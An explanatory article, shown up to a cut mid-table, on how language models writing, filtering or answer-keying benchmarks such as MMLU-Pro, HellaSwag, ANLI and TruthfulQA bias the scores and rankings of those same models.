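# Benchmarks Written, Filtered or Answer-Keyed by the Models They Measure

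## What does it mean for a model to help build its own test?

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks test language models, which are programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce text. Since about 2018, researchers have also used language models to help build these benchmarks. A model may write the questions, discard the ones it can answer, or supply the answers that count as correct. Researchers often test the same model, or a closely related one, on the finished benchmark, and the model's role in building it then shifts the score.

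### The parts of a benchmark

To make a benchmark, builders gather a pool of questions, select some, attach an answer key to each and choose a scoring rule. The *answer key* is the answer the benchmark counts as correct, whether or not it is true. An *item* is one question together with its answer key. A *wrong-key item* is an item whose answer key is false.

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. The candidate questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects), a website of science problems, and two collections of harder university material. The final test has 12,032 questions, most with ten options. To score a model's response, a small program searches it for a phrase of the form "answer is (C)" and compares the letter with the key. If the program finds no letter, it picks an option at random, so a model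 can earn a few points for answers it never gave.

A benchmark result gives readers a score for each model, usually the share of items on which the model's answer matches the key, and a ranking of the models by score. *Benchmark^2* (2026) uses separate notation for scores and rankings. One can then compare two benchmarks of the same skill by how closely their rankings agree, regardless of how high the scores are.

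A benchmark's scores can change without changing how the models rank. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI systems human exams, cites a finding that when researchers rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks, accuracy changed but the models kept their order. The paper adds that rankings hold steady only among models with the same training data. A flaw that lowers every model's score by five points does little harm to a ranking, but a model's role in building its own test can change the order, because it affects only the scores of that model and its relatives.

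### Why builders use models

The most pressing reason is that older tests stop distinguishing between the best systems, a problem called saturation. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023. Wang and colleagues noted that more than a year later, most leading models still scored between 86% and 87%. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They compared the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on each benchmark with the gap that statistical noise alone could produce, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. Discarding the questions that current models answer correctly takes almost no effort and gives the best models some room to score higher again.

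Cost is itself a reason to have models help build tests. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* that new human-written test sets are slow and expensive to make, and may not be feasible at all for languages with little data. Grading open-ended answers has the same problem. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as a grader in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* because human evaluation was too slow and costly to repeat for every new model.

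Difficulty is another reason to involve models. Most annotators probably can't write a question that challenges a leading model, or check its answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *SILENCER* that models have to take over test-writing as they reach and exceed human ability, citing an "inherent ceiling of human intelligence".

Cost is the hardest of these reasons to dispute. It is still unclear whether tests built by models last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks curated by experts saturated less than others of comparable age. Fully synthetic benchmarks also showed low saturation, but most of them are too recent for that to mean much.

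### Five roles

A model can enter the construction at several points, and the expected effect on its own score depends on where.

| Role | What the model does | Example | Expected push on that model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Answers candidate questions, so that builders can drop the ones it gets right | ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, with BERT and RoBERTa | Down |
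| Writer of questions | Produces the questions or texts | The translation tests of Xu and colleagues, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 | Up |
| Writer of wrong options | Produces the incorrect choices in a multiple-choice item | MMLU-Pro, with GPT-4-Turbo | Unclear |
| Writer of the key | Supplies the answer that counts as correct | The mathematics and language tests of Yuan and colleagues, with seven models | Up |
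| Judge | Scores free-form answers | MT-Bench, with GPT-4 | Up |

**Filter.** The *adversary model* is the model whose failures decide which items a benchmark keeps. In *adversarial filtering*, builders start from an existing pool and remove the items that the adversary model answers correctly or can easily predict. Well-known examples are the AFLite algorithm and the commonsense test HellaSwag. In *model-in-the-loop collection*, people write items while an adversary model answers them, and the builders keep the items it fails, as ANLI's builders did. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, also kept those that leading models had failed.

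Filtering out the items a model answers correctly lowers that model's score almost by definition, because the remaining items are the ones it got wrong. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that filtering with a strong adversary model lowered scores generally, and lowered them most for models that shared the adversary's base. The choice of adversary therefore determines which models lose the most. For MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues filtered MMLU with eight small models of 6 to 13 billion parameters and dropped 5,886 questions that more than four of them had answered correctly. Any further penalty, beyond the general drop in scores, therefore fell on small models and their relatives, which rank well below the top models.

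A *generator* is a model that writes a benchmark's questions, answer options or answer key. Xu and colleagues give two reasons why a generator might do well on its own questions. If it writes a text and a reference translation together, it may avoid passages it cannot translate. Its texts also contain its own habits of phrasing, which it handles better than other models do. *Self-bias* is the amount by which a model's standing on a benchmark it generated exceeds its standing on an independent measure. The independent measure is needed because a high score on the model's own benchmark may simply mean that the model is good.

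Writing a test's wrong options could raise or lower a model's score on that test. The model might recognise the options as false, or it might equally write options it finds plausible and then choose one of them. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to write the extra options for MMLU-Pro, and they state that the model gained no additional advantage from this.

In other cases, it is unclear whether a model's role in building a test affected its score. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL-32B to write the wrong options for a video test about young children's social behaviour. That model scored 66.4% on the public part of the test, behind two much smaller models from other developers, while a newer Qwen model came first with 76.0%. Without an independent measure of the same skill, neither score can show whether there was self-bias. *Turkish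 MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) used a Gemma model to choose five extra options for each question from the options of other questions, then tested the same model, which scored 57.5%. Bayram writes that the model's part in the selection "cannot be assigned a positive or negative effect" without other construction models to compare. These cases lack a *cross-generator test*, which means rebuilding a benchmark with a different generator to see whether scores or ranks change.

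Such a test needs generators whose outputs differ. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that different models wrote similar wrong options, which were generally unlike those written by people. The Qwen models' options were especially alike.

Extra options can also make a test less accurate, whoever wrote them, because an option marked wrong may be correct. In the MMLU-Pro review, Gemini-1.5-Pro flagged suspect options and human experts judged them, which turned up 2,266 such cases. In Bayram's test, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 93.7% to 83.1% on 981 questions when the number of options rose from five to ten. The drop was 24.4 points on questions flagged as negative ("which of these is *not*...") and 5.9 points on the rest. An option borrowed from another question can easily be a second correct answer to a negative question, so much of the added difficulty may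 come from ambiguity.

Finding out how much requires an *audit sample*, a random subset of items whose true answers people establish independently of the models involved. Bayram had 200 questions checked, but the records do not show what tools the reviewers used, and he acknowledges that this limits the audit.

A **judge** is a model that scores free-form answers in place of a fixed answer key. A judge that prefers its own style will raise its own score. MT-Bench consists of 80 questions written by people, with GPT-4 as the main judge. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the other two also favoured some rival models. Because the data were limited, the team did not conclude whether the bias was real. Xu and colleagues later studied question-writing and judging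 separately and together, and found that the bias was larger when one model did both.

### When the key and the model are wrong together

*Shared error* pushes up the score of a model that wrote the answer key. An error is shared when two models, or a model and the key, have the same wrong answer.

Suppose a generator writes the answer key for a ten-item test. One question asks for the capital of Australia, and the generator enters Sydney. It also gets one other answer wrong. When the generator takes the test, it repeats both mistakes and gets the other eight questions right, so it scores 10 out of 10 with only eight correct answers. A second model answers all ten questions correctly, including Canberra for the capital, but scores 8 out of 10. Nobody could tell from the scores alone that the second model is better.

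When a model writes the answer key, *related models* can also benefit. These share a developer, base model, training data or distillation source (a model whose outputs served as training material) with the key's writer, and so tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often in their mistakes. So did pairs of more accurate models, even from different developers, which means that using an unrelated model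 to generate the test may not solve the problem.

On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed an item picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the items, but a majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. An answer key based on that vote would have included the models' common mistakes.

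All these figures count any answer that differs from the published key as an error, but published keys contain mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. These were extreme cases, and the paper holds that the key is usually correct even when every model fails. Still, some of the answers counted as shared errors must be correct.

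### How this differs from contamination

Contamination, in which a model has seen the test items during training, is a separate and better-known problem. *PhysicsBench* (2026) says it inflates scores "through memorization rather than generalization". The effects described above can occur without it. Even a new item that the developer keeps secret may suit the tendencies of the model that generated it or repeat that model's mistakes.

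The two problems therefore need different remedies. Hiding a test or replacing its questions helps against memorisation but does nothing about a false key that the tested model would also have written. Replacing the questions can even introduce false keys if a model writes the new test, and Yuan and colleagues list contamination among the reasons researchers began using models to generate new tests.

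Contamination can also distort measurements of self-bias. Yuan and colleagues estimated self-bias by comparing each model's standing on generated tests with its standing on tests written by people. Some models did worse on generated tests in general. The team traced this to contamination, which had inflated those models' scores on the human-written tests, so any new test made them look weaker. Contamination can therefore hide self-bias in one model and exaggerate it in another that never saw the human-written tests.

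## How does adversarial filtering choose the questions?

Adversarial filtering began as a way to fix a flaw in tests written by people. One such test, SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), has about 550,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on the second sentences alone. It chose the right label 72.0% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. The wording of the second sentences revealed many of the answers, through clues that researchers call *annotation artifacts*.

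A filter uses a model to find these giveaways, or just easy questions, so that the builders can remove them. Some builders replace only the wrong answers that the model recognizes as wrong, while others delete the whole question or ask its writer to try again.

### Replacing the wrong answers a model can spot

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, made 113,000 multiple-choice questions from video captions. Each question gives one caption and the opening words of the next, and asks how the next one continues. If a woman has just sat down at a piano, for instance, the right ending has her setting her fingers on the keys. The right answer is normally the real caption, and the wrong ones come from a language model. The builders chose the wrong endings with a loop:

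1. The generator, a small language model trained on books and then on captions, writes 1,023 different endings for each question. The builders assign nine of them to the question.
2. They split the questions at random into 80% and 20%. On the larger part they train a *discriminator*, a model that learns to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. The discriminator scores the endings in the smaller part. A generated ending counts as easy if it scores lower than the real one.
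4. The builders replace two easy endings per question with others from the 1,023 that the discriminator scores higher.
5. They split the questions again, train the discriminator afresh, and continue until its accuracy stops falling.

The discriminator is the adversary model. Each cycle uses a new split, so the discriminator never classifies a question it has just trained on. An ending that survives is therefore hard to detect even for a discriminator trained on thousands of similar endings.

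SWAG's discriminator combined four small models that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length, word choice and predictability. Filtering reduced its accuracy from around 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then compared each real ending with five generated ones. The builders kept the real ending as the answer if a worker ranked it first or second, which happened 73.7% of the time. They threw out generated endings that the worker ranked best or called gibberish. The best model they tested in 2018 scored 59.2%, and a majority vote of five people scored 88%.

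A year later, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) ran the same loop with stronger models to build *HellaSwag*. OpenAI's first GPT wrote the endings, and the discriminator was BERT-Large, the larger version of a language model released in October 2018. *HellaSwag* also added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles.

Filtering alone did not produce a usable test. People answered only 60% of the filtered caption questions correctly, because some of the generated endings were reasonable. Over several rounds, workers marked the realistic endings and the builders replaced them, until human accuracy reached 94%. BERT's accuracy also rose. On the finished set of 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%.

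### Deleting the items a simple classifier can predict

The SWAG loop needs a generator that can supply endless wrong answers, and the builders must retrain the discriminator in every cycle, which is expensive with a model as large as BERT. AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", avoids both. Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced it in *WinoGrande* (2019), a test in which a model must work out what an ambiguous word refers to. AFLite deletes whole items from an existing pool:

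1. A language model converts each item into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its text. For WinoGrande, the builders first tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of their 53,000 items. They then discarded those 6,000, so that no item was both training material and candidate.
2. The builders divide the items at random into a training part and a held-out part. They train a linear classifier, a very simple model that adds up weighted numbers, to predict each item's label from its embedding, and they record its predictions on the held-out part. They repeat this with many random divisions.
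3. They compute a *predictability score* for each item.
4. They delete the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per cycle, provided the scores reach a threshold.
5. They start again with the remaining items. The process ends when too few items reach the threshold to fill a cycle's quota, or when the pool has shrunk to a set minimum.

The score of an item is a simple ratio:

score = (number of times the classifiers predicted its label correctly) ÷ (number of times they predicted its label)

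For SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues used 64 random divisions, a quota of 10,000 deletions per cycle and a threshold of 0.75. An item held out 58 times and classified correctly 51 times would score 51 ÷ 58 = 0.88 and could be deleted. The builders choose these settings. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), which applied AFLite to questions about the order of events, used 20 classifiers and removed items that scored above 0.8.

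The average score over all items estimates the classifiers' accuracy on items they have not seen. Ideally, the builders would find the subset of a given size on which that accuracy is lowest, but there are far too many subsets to check, so they approximate it by deleting the highest-scoring items a batch at a time.

In an invented example, a dataset has eight sentence pairs, four of which have the word "not" in the second sentence. The classifier's only input is whether "not" is there. For each held-out pair, it predicts the more common label among the training pairs that match on this feature. Each division of the data holds out one pair with "not" and one without.

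| Items | Contains "not"? | True label | Prediction when held out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Contradiction | Contradiction | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | Entailment (it follows) | Contradiction | 0 |
| 5, 6, 7 | No | Entailment | Entailment | 1 |
| 8 | No | Contradiction | Entailment | 0 |

The classifier labels six of the eight items correctly without understanding any of them. Suppose the quota is four deletions per cycle. The six items tie for the highest score, and the filter randomly deletes items 1, 2, 5 and 6. In the remaining items, 3, 4, 7 and 8, "not" occurs once with each label, so it no longer predicts the label. In the second cycle, when item 3 is held out, the only training item with "not" is item 4, an entailment, so the classifier gets item 3 wrong. It gets the other three wrong in the same way, so every score is 0 and the process ends.

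Without the quota, the filter would have removed all six predictable items in the first cycle. Only items 4 and 8 would remain, and the presence of "not" would then always signal entailment, which would reverse the original giveaway instead of removing it.

The deleted items may have been good questions, because AFLite measures only how easy their labels are to predict, not whether the items are well made. One pair that Le Bras and colleagues removed from SNLI states that a dog is catching a treat and then that the cat is not catching one. One pair that survived describes people throwing tomatoes at each other and then states that they are having a food fight.

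### Writing questions against a model

Model-in-the-loop collection doesn't need a pool of finished questions. *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI, 2019) uses the same task as SNLI. Nie and colleagues had people read passages, mostly from Wikipedia or the news, and write statements about them that the adversary model would label wrongly. They also had the writers explain their answers.

The team collected the data in three rounds. After each round, they set aside a new test set and trained a new model, so the benchmark is a series of tests, each written against a different model. The rounds became progressively harder and more complex.

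*Beat the AI* (2020) took the same approach to reading comprehension, in which a model answers questions about a passage. The resulting dataset is known as AdversarialQA.

People can find weaknesses that a linear classifier would miss, because they can change their line of attack when one fails. But the items they write then depend on their own ideas as well as on the model's failures. If writers discover that the model handles numbers badly, they have an incentive to keep writing about numbers. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) labelled the kinds of inference in all three of ANLI's development sets by hand, which is one way to find out what the writers produced.

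### Gates and panels

Many later benchmarks use a much simpler filter, with no trained discriminator. Developers have some models answer each question once, then use a fixed rule to decide whether to keep it. The aim is to make the test harder, not to remove a particular kind of giveaway.

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. Paid annotators wrote the questions and marked answers from four OpenAI models as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They could continue with a question only if at least one answer was incorrect. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Near the end, the team replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 so that the test would include some easier questions and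 could also be used to compare smaller models.

A question could pass even if three of the four models answered it correctly, so the rule is looser than the phrase "adversarially collected" suggests. Declining to answer also didn't count as a false answer, so the writer would have had to drop any question that all four models declined.

A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer. The team kept a question only if the two answers matched and their sources came from at least two different websites. After checking 1,000 questions with a third annotator, they estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. These requirements did not address other problems, such as an uneven spread of topics. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later cut the set to 1,000 questions to deal with incorrect answers, near-duplicates and over-represented topics.

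To build MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues tested the questions from the original MMLU on eight small models: four versions of Llama 2, two of Yi, and one each of Mistral and Gemma. A question passed this filter if at most four of the models answered it correctly. The researchers did not filter the questions from the science website and the university-level collections this way.

The choice of rule can greatly change a question's chance of surviving. Suppose each model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly and, for simplicity, that the models always attempt an answer and make errors independently. Under SimpleQA's rule, the question survives if at least one of four models fails, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Under MMLU-Pro's rule, it survives only about 6% of the time.

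But errors are not independent, especially among versions of one model. If the four models were always right or wrong together, the question would pass SimpleQA's filter 20% of the time. The real figure for four versions of GPT-4 is probably between 20% and 59%. Adding closely related models to a panel therefore changes its decisions less than adding the same number of independent models would.

GPT-4-Turbo helped produce MMLU-Pro's answer key and options, though it was not on the panel. The questions from the science website came with full written solutions, and GPT-4-Turbo extracted a short answer from each to serve as the key. It also wrote three wrong options for questions that had none, and later wrote six more to bring the usual four options up to ten. People compared the extracted answers with the original solutions, but experts later found 483 incorrect answers among the website questions,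 which Wang and colleagues attribute to flawed or incomplete extraction. The experts also deleted any "wrong" options that turned out to be correct, so only 83% of the questions have all ten.

The model extracted the answer key from a human solution, which is less risky than inventing one because a reviewer could check the key against the solution. The wrong options were much less constrained, since the model made them up.

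### The case for filtering

If a filter works as intended, scores should fall because the giveaways are gone, but models that can do the task should lose much less. Le Bras and colleagues tested this first on artificial data, where they knew the right rule. They arranged points in rings, so that a point's class depended on its ring, and then gave most of the points extra features that revealed the class. A linear classifier could not learn the rings, so it relied on the extra features. Across four versions of the data, its accuracy fell from between 74% and 84% before filtering to between 51% and 53% afterwards, close to chance. A more flexible classifier that could learn the rings had also been using the extra features, and its accuracy fell from between 84% and 97% to between 71% and 91%.

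After filtering, RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Filtering also left much less training data, so the team trained RoBERTa on a random subset of the same size as a control, and it scored 88.3%. Most of the drop therefore came from which items remained rather than how many. The repeated cycles also contributed to the drop, since RoBERTa scored 72.1% when the team instead used a single model to delete the most predictable items in one pass. On two related language tests, filtering similarly lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from over 90% to 66.2% on one and 77.7% on the other.

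Human performance on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering, although the paper's summary states that it "still remains high". The drop is a third of RoBERTa's, but it is not negligible. RoBERTa was 4.5 points ahead of the human figure before filtering and 15.2 points behind it afterwards, which supports the view that the original scores overstated the model's ability. However, the human drop means that filtering also removed items that were easy for legitimate reasons, as Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge, and it may have left a larger share of items with disputed labels.

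They also argue that if the deleted items mostly taught shortcuts, a model trained on the rest should do better on tests that don't reward those shortcuts. One such test, HANS, contains sentence pairs that share many words even though the second sentence does not follow from the first. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on the three parts of HANS after training on different versions of SNLI.

| Training data | Shared words | Shared phrase | Shared clause |
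|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI (550,000 pairs) | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random subset (182,000) | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered subset (182,000) | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

The model did better here when trained on a third of the data, chosen by AFLite, than when trained on all of it. But on several other sets of test questions, training on the full data worked slightly better, and on questions that needed world knowledge, training on the random subset worked best. With images, a model trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4% on a set of unusual photographs, compared with 8.5% for a model trained on a random 40% and 20.6% for one trained on the complete data.

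These results are good evidence that AFLite finds real shortcuts in SNLI, but weaker support for using the filtered set as a test. The team kept 182,000 pairs for the training experiments but only 92,000 for the benchmark on which RoBERTa scored 62.6%. They did not show that the harsher filter still removed mainly shortcuts.

### What the filter's own model cannot detect

A filter can remove only the giveaways that its own model is able to use. The SNLI experiment shows this directly, because Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite with embeddings from three models of different strength. With embeddings from an older model, RoBERTa still scored 78.9% on the filtered set. With BERT's it scored 71.4%, and with RoBERTa's own 62.6%. The older model's filter had missed patterns that RoBERTa could exploit. (The next section asks whether this is fair to the model that did the filtering.)

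SWAG had already shown how quickly a filter can become outdated. Its builders warned in August 2018 that their filter models were "purely stylistic" and that subtle artifacts probably remained. Their own results suggested this too, since their best model scored about 43% from the endings alone, when chance was 25%. BERT appeared two months later and, according to *BERT* (2018), beat the best model in the SWAG paper by 27.1 points, nearly matching human performance.

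*HellaSwag* investigated how BERT had scored so well on SWAG, an earlier benchmark. BERT scored 86.7% with full questions and 74.8% without the context, so most of its success came from the endings themselves. The team then also shuffled the words of every ending, which left nothing that could reasonably test common sense. BERT still scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had managed with the questions intact, because it had largely learned to recognise machine-written text.

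A stronger discriminator alone would not have made SWAG hard for BERT. When the team reran the filtering with BERT-Large as the discriminator and SWAG's original generator, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. The generator's text was so unlike human writing that there were too few convincing endings to choose from. With endings from GPT, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

HellaSwag solved that problem for the models of 2019, but its design made it vulnerable to later ones. The filter kept wrong endings that BERT classed as plausible, and human reviewers then removed those that people also found plausible, leaving wrong endings that people found absurd. A model that can recognise absurd text about as well as people can will often find the right ending without reading the question.

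Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, tested whether this had happened. They gave ten language models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, the four endings without the question. On average, the models chose the same ending as they had with the question 68% of the time. All ten models chose the right ending on 18% of the items. If they were guessing independently, they would all be right on about one item in a million. Replacing the question with "Lorem ipsum" filler text gave similar results.

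The 68% figure does not necessarily indicate a fault, because a model may pick the same ending with and without the question when the right ending is both the best match and the most natural sentence. The accuracies are easier to interpret. According to the paper's figures, OLMo 2, the most accurate of the ten models, scored about 87% with the question and 65% without it. The question helped, but the model got most of the way from 25% to 87% using the endings alone.

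Memorisation could also explain high scores on a test that had been public for six years. Chizhov and colleagues doubt it is the main cause, because the models often repeated their wrong answers too, which a model that had memorised the answer key would not do. They can't rule it out for models whose training data is secret.

Their audit also suggests which cues the models were using. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, check all 10,042 questions in the public test set, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of two people. Gemini found language errors in the wrong endings of 68.6% of questions, but in only 24.1% of the right endings. In 85.1% of questions, it rated at least one wrong ending implausible whatever the context. In one such ending, the advice for improving the colour of a car seat is "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". An earlier audit by Edwin Chen in 2023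 found errors in 36% of a sample of 300 questions, but the results are hard to compare because Chizhov and colleagues looked for more kinds of fault.

WinoGrande did much better on the same check. Without the question, Gemma 3, another Google model, scored 49.8% on WinoGrande, which is chance level with two options, and 64.6% on HellaSwag. Chizhov and colleagues attribute the WinoGrande result to its one-word answers. A single word has little room for bad grammar or an odd style, whether the builders filter with AFLite or another method.

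The HellaSwag team expected models to beat their test eventually, and proposed building a new one each time with the best generator and discriminator available. This works only while generators make mistakes people can see. As generators improve, more of their "wrong" endings will be sensible continuations, and human reviewers will have to throw them out. Eventually, very few usable wrong answers will remain.

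## Is a filtered test unfair to the model it was filtered against?

Suppose three models, A, B and C, each answer 800 of 1,000 items correctly. A builder uses A as the adversary model and keeps only the 200 items that A fails. B, a close relative of A, fails 140 of those 200. C, from another developer, fails 80.

| Model | Score on all 1,000 items | Failures among the 200 kept items | Score on the filtered test |
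|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 200 | 0% |
| B | 80% | 140 | 30% |
| C | 80% | 80 | 60% |

The filtered test separates equally good models by 60 points. Their ranking depends only on how many of A's errors each model shares. If the builder had filtered against C instead, C would have scored 0% and A 60%.

C also loses 20 points. If its errors were unrelated to A's, it would still score 80% on the kept items, as it does on the full pool. It scores 60% because some items are hard for most models, and the filter is meant to find those items. B loses a further 30 points because it resembles A.

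A stronger model can even score below a weaker one. Suppose D answers 850 of the 1,000 items correctly, and 120 of its 150 failures are on items that A also failed. D scores 40% on the filtered test, 20 points below C.

### Why the adversary can score above zero

A may well score above 0% on a retest, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose A always answers 750 of the items correctly, always fails 150, and has an even chance on the other 100. The filter keeps about 200 items: the 150 that A always fails and about 50 that it happened to fail. On the retest, A gets about half of those 50 right, so it scores about 25 out of 200, or 12.5%, without having improved.

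In general, if p is A's chance of answering an item correctly, then

expected score on the second attempt = sum of p(1 − p) ÷ sum of (1 − p)

with both sums taken over the original items. If A is always right or always wrong on each item, the result is 0%. If A has the same 80% chance on every item, it scores 80% again, because the filter has selected nothing except bad luck.

Filtering makes low scores hard to interpret. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) tested questions on leading models before submission and rejected those the models answered correctly. On the text-only questions, GPT-4o scored 2.3% and o3-mini 13.4%. A model used in the filtering could score a few percent just because its answers vary between attempts.

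Builders can reduce the role of luck by running the adversary several times on each question. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decision-making, scored Claude Haiku 4.5 against a checklist for each question. It kept a question only if the model met, on average, no more than 60% of the checklist over five attempts.

### Eighteen adversaries, four datasets

In the SNLI experiments of Le Bras and colleagues, RoBERTa scored lower when the filter used its own embeddings than when it used BERT's. That might mean the filter was unfair to RoBERTa, or only that RoBERTa, the stronger model, made a stronger filter. Telling these apart requires testing many models against many adversaries. Phang and colleagues did this with 18 models, using each as an adversary and testing all 18 on every filtered set. The models included versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, and none had more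 than 1.5 billion parameters.

They used four datasets: SNLI, the similar MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They wanted to filter only the evaluation items, so they changed AFLite. They trained its classifiers on the training data alone, then used them to delete predictable items from both the training and evaluation sets. They put no limit on how many evaluation items a round could delete, and in most cases the first round deleted more than half.

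The adversary and the tested model were never the same trained system. The team trained each adversary on a small part of the training data, such as 10% of MNLI, and the tested models on nearly all of it. A RoBERTa model evaluated on a RoBERTa-filtered test was therefore in B's position rather than A's. The team averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

Stronger adversaries lowered most models' scores. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the large version of DeBERTa v3. Guessing would give about 33%. On the two commonsense tests, most models stayed far above chance. The weakest models did slightly better as the adversaries grew stronger, possibly because weak models rely on simple shortcuts. A weak adversary leaves in the items on which those shortcuts fail, while a strong adversary removes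 them because it answers them correctly.

To isolate the effect of a shared base, the team compared each model's rank on the full set with its rank on the set filtered by its own base model. Almost every model fell, usually by several places, and none rose. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. Random shuffling would have moved some low-ranked models up, so this pattern is good evidence that filtering specifically penalizes models that share the filter's base.

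Rankings were also unstable when the adversary and the tested model had different bases. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the results may be noisier because a strong filter leaves mostly hard items, on which models do little better than chance. With the strongest adversaries, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI. If those scores were evenly spread, neighbours in the ranking would be about 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 items remained, the sampling error on each score would be about 1.5 points, so the exact order would mean very little.

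Noise can explain much of the instability. Several models were nearly tied before filtering, and the best five on SNLI scored between 92.6% and 93.1%. On Cosmos QA, where full-set scores ranged from 41.6% to 87.6%, stronger models still tended to rank higher after filtering. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of public leaderboards, found that uncertain rankings are common and predicts them wherever closely matched models are compared on a limited pool of tasks. Filtering shrinks the pool and can bring scores closer together.

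Noise can't explain RoBERTa-Large's scores on ANLI. People wrote ANLI's items to fool a model, which was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the next two. Phang and colleagues trained models on only SNLI and MNLI, then tested them on all three rounds. On the second and third rounds, most models scored at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better, while RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance. A model that guesses will still get about a third of the items right. To score lower, it has to favor wrong answers, and the newly trained RoBERTa-Large did so on items written to fool an earlier RoBERTa-Large.

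The evidence on tests written by people is still thin, because new datasets of this kind are expensive and only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for the existing ones. On AdversarialQA, which had three adversaries, questions written against stronger adversaries were again harder for all models, and there were signs that they were especially hard for the adversary itself. A 2022 version of the study added a third method, in which a program alters existing items until a model fails them, and found unstable rankings there too.

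Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they left out models like GPT-3 and, apart from checking annotator agreement, did not examine what made the surviving items hard. They still consider adversarial datasets a workable way to make harder tests, but advise testing a wide range of models and never judging a dataset's difficulty by the adversary's score.

### TruthfulQA's filtered and unfiltered questions

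A filter can also distort a scientific finding. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer falsely because of a popular misconception. It reported that larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, and attributed this to larger models being better at learning their training text, including its falsehoods.

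The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, was also used to filter about half the questions. Lin and colleagues wrote a first batch, tested it on that model several times with random variation in the answers, and removed the questions the model consistently answered correctly. That left 437 "filtered" questions. They then wrote 380 "unfiltered" ones without testing them on the model. If the largest model came last only because the filter worked against it, it should not come last on the unfiltered questions.

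Lin and colleagues published average truth scores, from 0 to 1, for all the questions together and for the unfiltered ones. The scores on the filtered questions can be calculated from these.

| Model | Parameters | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3 (the adversary) | 175 billion | 0.14 | 0.28 |
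| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 0.24 | 0.29 |

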